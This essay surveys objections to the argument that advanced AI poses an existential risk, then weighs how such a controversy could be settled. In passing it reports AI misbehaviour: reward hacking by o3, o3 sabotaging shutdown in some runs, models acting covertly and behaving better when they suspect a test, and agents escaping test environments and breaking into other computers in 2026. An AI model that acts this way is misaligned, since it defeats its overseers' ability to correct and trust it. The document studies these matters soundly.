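Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments from inside the community that produced them. He worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and set out his doubts in a 2018 talk, then at length in a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. He had two main objections.

He thought that the classic arguments relied on AI progress being sudden. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often described a world much like ours in which one system quickly becomes far more capable than everything else. If progress is gradual, people will meet weaker versions of the same problems first. They can study a system that deceives its users in small ways, for example, before anyone builds one that could deceive a government.

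He also objected to inferring what is likely from what is possible. The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are claims about the whole range of goals an AI could have, but engineers don't pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's parts would never fly, but this tells us almost nothing about how safe aeroplanes are, because designers aim for the rare arrangements that do. Developers also improve an AI's abilities and its behaviour together. A household robot that keeps destroying the furniture is still incompetent, rather than capable with a bad goal, because learning what its owners want is part of learning the job.

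Defenders conceded much of this, mostly by changing their arguments. Paul Christiano had already said in 2018 that he expected fairly gradual progress, and he described ways that people could lose control without a sudden leap. Richard Ngo restated the case in 2020 for systems that learn from data. Carlsmith's report does not rely on an intelligence explosion and gives separate reasons why developers might build and deploy power-seeking systems.

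These versions answer Garfinkel's point about sudden progress, since problems can accumulate gradually until nobody can correct them. They only partly answer his other point. Developers do aim for good behaviour, but they can reward only the behaviour they see. A system with the goal of helping and a system with the goal of getting high marks will behave alike until the second finds a way to get the marks without helping. This is a reason to expect some bad goals in practice, whereas the size of the space of possible minds is not. It doesn't show how often such goals will be dangerous, or whether developers will catch them in time.

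Garfinkel's critique has held up better than the others because he identified a gap in the classic arguments that their defenders then had to fill with evidence about real training. He thought those arguments justified less confidence than many of his colleagues had, but that the risk still deserved more work.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University dispute the risk argument's picture of how AI would affect society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

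1. A better AI model changes nothing until people turn it into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.
2. These later stages move at the speed of people and institutions, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous.
3. Power comes from being able to change the world, and people can limit this ability even in very intelligent systems. They can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it and require human approval.
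4. Companies will not give important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A machine that follows instructions in an absurdly literal way would fail long before anyone put it in charge of anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prepare to withstand many kinds of harm and should avoid drastic measures against superintelligence, such as concentrating AI in a few hands. They describe their position as a worldview and accept that their opponents also have a coherent one.

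The first two steps have held up fairly well so far. Todd found that AI's abilities grew fast while its effects on employment and output stayed small. This is the gap between invention and widespread use that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

But AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt it. METR's result suggests that they are doing so on a large scale. A company could therefore build much more capable AI while the rest of the economy has hardly adapted to the last version, so slow adoption might even leave society less prepared.

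Their claims about control have held up less well. The agents that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 did so before anyone had given them an important job, so the need to build a long record of safe use first did not stop them. Extending trust gradually also gives little protection against a system that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this behavior as an engineering problem that researchers can work on. They could reply that the attacks caused limited damage and that better security would have prevented them, as LeCun believes.

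They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events. Specialised systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. This doesn't refute the prediction, since equalling human forecasters isn't doing much better than them, but it leaves little margin for an argument about the limits of intelligence.

Fisher and Severini help to explain why evidence changes people's views so little here. Both sides can point to history. Sceptics note that individual technologies level off. The futurist Ray Kurzweil agrees, but argues that each is replaced by another that improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Nobody can tell which pattern AI will follow just from knowing how a neural network works.

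### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most popular objection in the press is about the debate itself. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, an editorial in *Nature* and Thorstad in a blog post have all argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, false information and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning. They start from four supposed effects of talking about existential risk:

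- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

A further premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

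Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence for the effects weak. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no commercial interest. Greater investment could also pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

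One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so they are not neutral. They may also dismiss the first effect too quickly. People who feared dangerous AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, so concern about the risk has probably helped speed up AI development.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

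Random assignment makes this good evidence of how headlines affect readers' concerns in the short term. It is weaker evidence about politicians and funders, who have limited time and money. A person can worry about two things at once, but a month that a legislature spends on one bill is unavailable for others. Thorstad makes a related complaint that belief in the singularity helped move donations away from global health and development. This kind of displacement is real because donors have limited money, although in his example it harms poor people rather than the victims of biased software.

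More importantly, distraction has no bearing on whether the risk argument is sound. Talking about extinction from AI may distract people from bias even if the probability of extinction is 5%, and may do no harm even if the probability is zero. The objection could show that people should discuss the risk differently or less often, but only if they already have some idea how large it is.

Swoboda and colleagues discuss two other popular objections that do concern the risk itself. According to the "Argument from Human Frailty", the danger comes from people and their failings, not from AI. This is a reasonable warning about misuse, but it mostly adds another route to catastrophe, because more capable tools make careless or malicious people more dangerous.

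The "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" relies on people having many opportunities to stop AI before it threatens humanity. This challenges the last two premises, and it is stronger than the old advice to pull the plug because it doesn't depend on a single moment. But a checkpoint is useful only if somebody notices it and acts. Anthropic had defined an early warning threshold in advance and invited outside review. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. They also found that the company's public report understated how fast progress was accelerating.

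### Which objections could defeat the argument?

An objection can be correct and still leave most of the risk argument intact. The table shows how much each objection would change the argument if it succeeded completely.

| Objection | What it attacks | Effect on the risk argument if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad and Naam, on explosive growth | The claim that the final stretch may be quick | Later date and more time to prepare, so a lower probability |
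| Müller and Cannon, on the meaning of "intelligence" | The link between superintelligence and bad goals | Defeats the classic version, unless defenders use one meaning throughout |
| Garfinkel, on possible and likely goals | The step from what AI could want to what it will want | Lower probability, by an amount that depends on how training works |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, on adoption | The speed at which AI gains influence | Later date and lower probability |
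| Narayanan and Kapoor, on control | The claim that developers may fail to contain AI | Defeats the argument if people can reliably control even superintelligence |
| Distraction | The value of discussing the risk | None |

Only two of the objections in the table could defeat the argument. Häggström's reply answers Müller and Cannon's objection. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control would be decisive if it held for every developer and for AI far more capable than today's, but they argue only that control is achievable. To reject the risk argument outright, they would also have to show that nobody will seriously fail to achieve it.

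Together, the remaining objections can still matter a great deal. Dr. Maren, the invented researcher, gave each of five premises a 55% chance and arrived at a 5% risk. If Garfinkel and Narayanan and Kapoor persuaded her to lower two of those premises to 30%, her estimate would fall to about 1.5%, though many people would still consider that too large to ignore.

### Is good criticism still scarce?

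Newer criticism has appeared in better venues than older criticism. Between 2008 and 2017, most critics wrote on blogs, and academics who wanted to cite the best objection to a fast takeoff had to cite a collection of blog posts. Thorstad's article appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, Müller and Cannon's in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, and Hoes and Gilardi's in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. But venue is a poor guide to quality. Garfinkel's critique, the one defenders took most seriously, came out as a talk and a podcast, and Naam published his estimate on a friend's blog.

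The recent criticism is also more precise. Hanson had to guess how many doublings an AI would need to take over the world. Thorstad could cite measurements of falling research productivity, and Naam gave a figure that can be checked against new data. METR's data may already contradict it.

Academic critics have engaged unevenly with the arguments for existential risk. By the five tests of serious criticism, Thorstad does well at stating his opponents' arguments and saying where they fail. But the defences he examines most closely date from 2010 and 2014, before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky answered each other within days and could correct misunderstandings as they went. Academic critics and defenders now often write years apart and about different versions of the argument.

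Swoboda and colleagues think there is still very little good criticism of the existential-risk view. They say that hardly any scholarly work besides Müller and Cannon's paper systematically develops a case against it. A later survey of the literature, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), lists eleven works that criticise the idea of an intelligence explosion or the way people argue about catastrophic risk, or that debate or catalogue such criticism. But Roman Yampolskiy, one of the academics most worried about AI, wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven.

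The shortage exists because a researcher who thinks the risk argument is silly has little reason to spend a year refuting it, while someone who finds it convincing may build a career on it. The published record therefore probably makes the argument look stronger than it would if both sides had put in equal effort. The shortage is worst for the sixth premise. None of the objections in the table is mainly about whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI, even though Lazar and Marcus both give doubts about this premise as a main reason for not expecting extinction.

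## What would show that the question is no longer open to debate?

Researchers can stop arguing about a question before anyone has answered it, and a few can keep disputing it after nearly everyone else considers it settled. Philosophers and historians of science have proposed several ways to tell whether a question is settled. Their standards give different results for three claims in the debate: that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, that AI could accelerate its own development, and that advanced AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe.

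### How controversies end

Closure is the end of a controversy. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), calls it "an outcome, not a process", and points out that a controversy can end without reaching the truth. His chapter appeared in *Scientific Controversies*, a book edited by Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan. As Beder (1991) explains in *Controversy and Closure*, Engelhardt and Caplan distinguish five kinds of closure:

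- **Loss of interest:** people move on without resolving anything.
- **Force:** an authority imposes a decision, or one side loses its funding.
- **Consensus:** people come to agree on one position, whether or not the evidence supports it.
- **Negotiation:** the sides accept a procedure or compromise that none of them may think best.
- **Sound argument:** the sides freely agree because they accept the same facts.

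At Asilomar in 2017, AI researchers reached something close to a negotiated settlement. They kept only the principles that at least 90% of attendees supported, and people who disagreed about the size of the risk could sign them all. A government ban on superintelligence would end part of the policy dispute by force, but researchers would know no more about the danger than before.

Beder warns that authorities can present one kind of closure as another. In Sydney, Water Board engineers agreed among themselves to pipe sewage into deeper water, won over the politicians, and then used scientific studies to persuade the public. The matter seemed closed and construction was well under way when almost 250,000 people gathered at Bondi Beach in 1989 to protest. An AI company could likewise settle a safety question internally and convince a government while scientists elsewhere remained unpersuaded.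 The 2009 AAAI panel explained so little of its reasoning that outsiders couldn't tell whether its members had agreed because of sound arguments.

### What did the theory predict?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged a research programme, a series of theories that share core assumptions, by its predictions. In the 1973 lecture *Science and Pseudoscience*, he called a programme progressive if it leads people to discover new facts, and degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to fit facts they already know. Newton's physics let Edmond Halley predict a comet's return. Marxists predicted revolution in the most industrialised countries, and later explained why it had not come.

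According to *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from Lakatos's work, a fact counts as new only if the rival theory makes it improbable or even rules it out. Some of the predicted facts must also turn out to be true.

The risk argument suits this test unusually well because its defenders made many of their predictions before anyone had built an AI that could confirm them.

| Prediction | Source | Record by late 2026 |
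|---|---|---|
| An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, or an intelligence explosion by 2021 | Good, 1965; Yudkowsky, 1996 | Failed |
| One project will leave all the others behind | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Not so far; several companies have advanced together |
| AI will earn reward in ways its designers did not want | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | Borne out |
| An AI with a goal will resist shutdown | *What is Friendly AI?*, 2001; Omohundro, 2008 | Happened in some tests, but researchers dispute why |
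| AI may behave well under observation and worse otherwise | Bostrom, 2014 | Partly borne out in tests |
| AI will help to design better AI | Good, 1965 | Borne out; METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI |
| This help will cause an intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Untested |
| People will permanently lose control | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others | Untested |

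The evidence on reward is the clearest. In 2025 METR caught OpenAI's o3 model interfering with the timing of its code to make the code seem faster. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning showed they suspected a test.

The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. In 2025, Palisade Research gave o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned that it would be shut down partway through. Even when told to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Instrumental convergence predicts this resistance, but Neel Nanda and a colleague at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that it disappeared once the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. The rival theory, that models roughly follow confusing instructions, explains the result at least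 as well, so the result is not much of a new fact by Lakatos's definition.

The agents that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026 are stronger evidence. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the typical researcher gave less than an even chance that some AI systems would take actions to attain power by 2043. On that view, it was improbable that agents would break into another organisation's computers seventeen years before that date, although LeCun and others would say that the break-in shows bad security rather than a drive for power.

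Lakatos also warned that people who search hard enough are likely to find new supporting evidence even for an absurd programme (Today in Science History's *Imre Lakatos Quotations*). Safety researchers run thousands of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so we can learn little from a few alarming results unless we know how many tests provoked none.

Defenders have also had to explain some surprises, such as language models grasping human values better than many people expected in the 2010s. They usually answer that the theory was never that AI would misunderstand human values, only that it might not share them. Bostrom's 2012 version of the orthogonality thesis does allow for this. But if good behaviour can always be explained as an AI hiding its goals, while bad behaviour confirms that its goals are bad, no behaviour can count against the theory. For the theory to remain progressive,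 its defenders would have to say in advance how often, and in which conditions, they expect hidden goals to affect what an AI does in ways we can observe.

Some revisions to the theory have held up well. In 2018 Paul Christiano expected fairly gradual progress instead of one sudden leap, and events since have fitted his version better than Yudkowsky's. Lakatos also thought people should be patient with young research programmes, which can take decades to produce successful predictions.

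### When is agreement a sign of knowledge?

People can agree because they share a bias or an enemy. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we may infer knowledge from agreement only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He gives three conditions:

1. Everyone in the agreement uses the same standards of evidence and the same basic terms.
2. The agreement rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to point the same way.
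3. The people who agree are socially diverse.

All three are matters of degree. To show why the third is necessary, Miller imagines that many different kinds of study find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund every one. Knowledge would then no longer be the best explanation for the studies' agreement.

Miller's real example is stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused them, when the usual cause was a bacterium. Three separate influences favoured this mistake: an eminent scientist had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from lifelong antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

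Peter Vickers, another philosopher, offers a simpler test that considers only the scientific community, not the evidence. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he argues that a claim will last if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a "scientific fact". He says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. A claim that falls short may still be true.

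Miller and Vickers could disagree about the same survey. Suppose 96% of AI researchers called some claim about AI a fact, but each meant something different by "goal" or "control". Their agreement would meet Vickers's numerical threshold but not Miller's first condition. The acid theory of ulcers might be a counterexample to Vickers, but nobody asked a large sample of doctors in 1970 whether it was a fact, so we can't tell.

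The 95% figure is also very hard to establish, because people who ignore a survey may disagree with those who answer it. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024) by having a colleague at each institution send out a single question that takes ten seconds to answer. They invited 20,085 scientists and 6,807 replied, or 34%. That is a good response rate for a survey of this kind, but establishing 95% agreement would still require assumptions about the two-thirds who didn't reply.

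The AI field has few institutions for reaching agreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds "a complete void on consensus formation" and argues that the field's main conference should fill it. One existing method is the Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. In one such study in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds and listed dangerous capabilities among the likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years (Noetel, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). A Delphi study can show where experts agree, but they may move towards the group's answer either because they have learned something or because they dislike standing out.

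### Three claims, four standards

| Standard | AI can pursue unintended goals | AI could accelerate its own development | Advanced AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of closure | Near closure by sound argument for simple cases; open for lasting goals of an AI's own | Near closure for a modest speed-up; open for an explosion | Open |
| Lakatos: new facts | Progressive, though rivals can explain some of the results | Progressive on the speed-up; early dates failed | Main prediction untested |
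| Miller: signs of knowledge | Theory, tests and incidents agree; people still use "goal" differently | Several kinds of data agree, but much of the evidence comes from AI companies | Fails the first two conditions; people on both sides share funders or colleagues |
| Vickers: 95% call it a fact | No suitable survey | No suitable survey; typical researchers gave even odds to a strong version | Far below the threshold |

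The first two claims are easy to accept in a weak form. Hardly anyone denies that training can produce a system that games its score, and even LeCun could agree with that. The risk argument depends on stronger forms of both claims, so anyone who calls either one "settled" should say which form they mean.

The third claim falls far short of Miller's first condition. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could not agree on where an estimate should start, and Thomas Dietterich complained to Scientific American about the assumptions behind ESPAI's questions.

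By a looser standard, the third claim might even be settled as false. The philosopher Emily Robertson, quoted on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, calls a question controversial as long as most informed people are not yet satisfied that anyone has found the best answer. Most AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI gave a catastrophe less than a 10% chance, and even at the 2026 summit on existential risk the median estimate was 25%. Most informed people therefore reject the word "probably", but they have not agreed that the risk is negligible.

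Researchers can only settle the third claim by first settling its premises, since a permanent loss of control would come too late to be useful evidence. The case for it would become much stronger if systems more capable than today's kept defeating serious attempts to control them, in tests by teams with different funders, and if disaster specialists agreed that people could not recover. The case against it would become much stronger if developers across the industry, not just one careful company, controlled clearly superhuman systems for years, even when those systems had real opportunities to escape. The developers would also need to explain from the systems' inner workings why control had held.

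### Funding, careers and an internal critic

Agreement is less informative when people are penalized for disagreeing. In December 2021 the existential-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that their field lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a set of ideas that the field's leading authors shared. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and the published version was the 28th.

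Cremer wrote afterwards that the two of them had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some people had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures could lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She did not know whether those fears were warranted. Other people thanked her privately but said they would not have dared to write the paper, and some asked her not to link their names to its arguments.

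Some reviewers replied that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism. William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, said he was pained by her account and offered to fund or otherwise support detailed criticism. In 2022 the movement offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself. These are good responses, but winning a prize from the movement doesn't show whether a critic could build a career on criticising it.

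Cremer also said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. This could be bias, but reviewers close to the movement also knew the literature best and may have found real faults in the paper. Most of what we know about the private exchanges comes from her. Still, even an unfounded fear of losing money would keep some critics quiet.

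Published opinion can misrepresent a field when one side is more likely to stay silent. Suppose that 40 of 100 specialists doubt the risk argument, but only 8 of them publish their views, compared with 48 of the 60 who accept it. Doubters will then seem to make up 14% of the field instead of 40%. In universities, the pressure to stay silent often falls on the other side, because academics who take superintelligence seriously have risked ridicule. The two pressures don't cancel out, because they make safety researchers look more united in their worry than they are, and academics more united in their doubt.

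Experts sometimes hide disagreement deliberately. Miller describes a 1956 report in which leading American geneticists presented a united view of the dangers of radiation, although they disagreed widely about safe levels. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Senior AI staff may have hidden concern in a similar way. Jacob Coxon claims that they expressed fear in private and chose calmer words for the press.

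Temperament may also affect experts' views. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". If he is right, experts in a field that attracts people of one temperament will agree more than the evidence justifies.

### Acting while the question is open

In 1976 volcanologists argued in public about whether La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, was about to erupt violently. The authorities moved more than 70,000 people out of the area for months, and no major eruption came. The evacuation was expensive, but the authorities could not have waited for the scientists to agree, because the volcano could have erupted before they did.

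The usual argument for acting under uncertainty compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent:

expected harm prevented = reduction in probability × size of the harm.

Suppose a research programme would lower the chance of human extinction from 5% to 4.9%. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation. That would justify a very large budget even if we give no weight to future generations. Dr. Maren, who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, could accept this argument because it does not depend on extinction being likely.

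The main objection is that the same arithmetic lets tiny probabilities outweigh all other considerations. If 10³⁰ people could live in the future, then lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Yudkowsky named an extreme version "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your disbelief.

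One reply is that the case for AI safety doesn't need tiny probabilities or vast future populations. Aviation regulators routinely guard against events far less likely than 1%. Ignoring any probability below some threshold is a weaker reply, because every threshold is arbitrary and people could divide a large risk into many small ones that each fall below it.

That reply works only if the probability is around 1% or more. One group's answers fell nearly a millionfold when researchers asked for odds in the form "1 in X". A millionth of 5% would mean 400 expected deaths, and a programme that removed a fiftieth of the risk would save 8 lives instead of 8 million. The expected-harm argument is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking that the probability is not tiny. The success of some of the theory's early predictions is a better reason than the survey median.

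A precaution can also make things worse, as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic may have done. While the question is open, steps such as testing models and preparing for emergencies are therefore easier to justify than a permanent ban or a race to build superintelligence first, because they are easy to reverse and would help in many possible futures.

### Who has to prove what?

While the question is open, neither side can prove its case, so what companies may do depends on who has the burden of proof. They may keep building advanced AI if critics must show that it is dangerous, but they have to stop if they must show that it is safe.

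The choice can also affect what researchers find. Beder describes a five-year study of 43 British beaches, published in 1959, that attributed a case of typhoid to bathing only if the patient had swum in water known to contain the same organism and nothing else could explain the illness. The researchers in effect presumed the water was safe unless proven harmful, and they found a "negligible" risk. From the early 1950s onwards, American researchers instead compared swimmers at polluted beaches with a control group, and they found a significant risk of stomach illness.

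One answer puts the burden of proof on people who predict that AI will transform society. Fisher and Severini place the heaviest burden on those who call the change inevitable, such as Vernor Vinge, who was more certain that superhuman intelligence would come than about how anyone would build it. They place a lighter burden on Bostrom, who treated the change as likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Forecasts of upheaval have often failed, and restricting AI would deprive people of medicines and other benefits, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence first.

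The opposite answer is that developers bear the burden of proof because they create the risk and everyone else is exposed to it. Governments already require the makers of drugs and aircraft to show that their products are safe. The October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence takes the same approach, and would keep the ban until there is broad scientific agreement that development can be safe. If "broad" meant Vickers's 95% threshold, the ban might never end.

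Both answers are right about different things. Anyone who states a probability should give reasons for it, whether it is 90% or one in a million. A developer should give more evidence the harder its action would be to undo. Training a small model in a sealed laboratory requires little justification, but releasing a system that might make copies of itself that no one could shut down requires a great deal. The evidence need not be a proof of safety, which Goertzel and Karnofsky doubted anyone could provide. Aircraft makers use tests and the records of earlier aircraft to show that crashes will be very rare, not that they are impossible. The developers of the first superintelligence would have no records of earlier ones to use.
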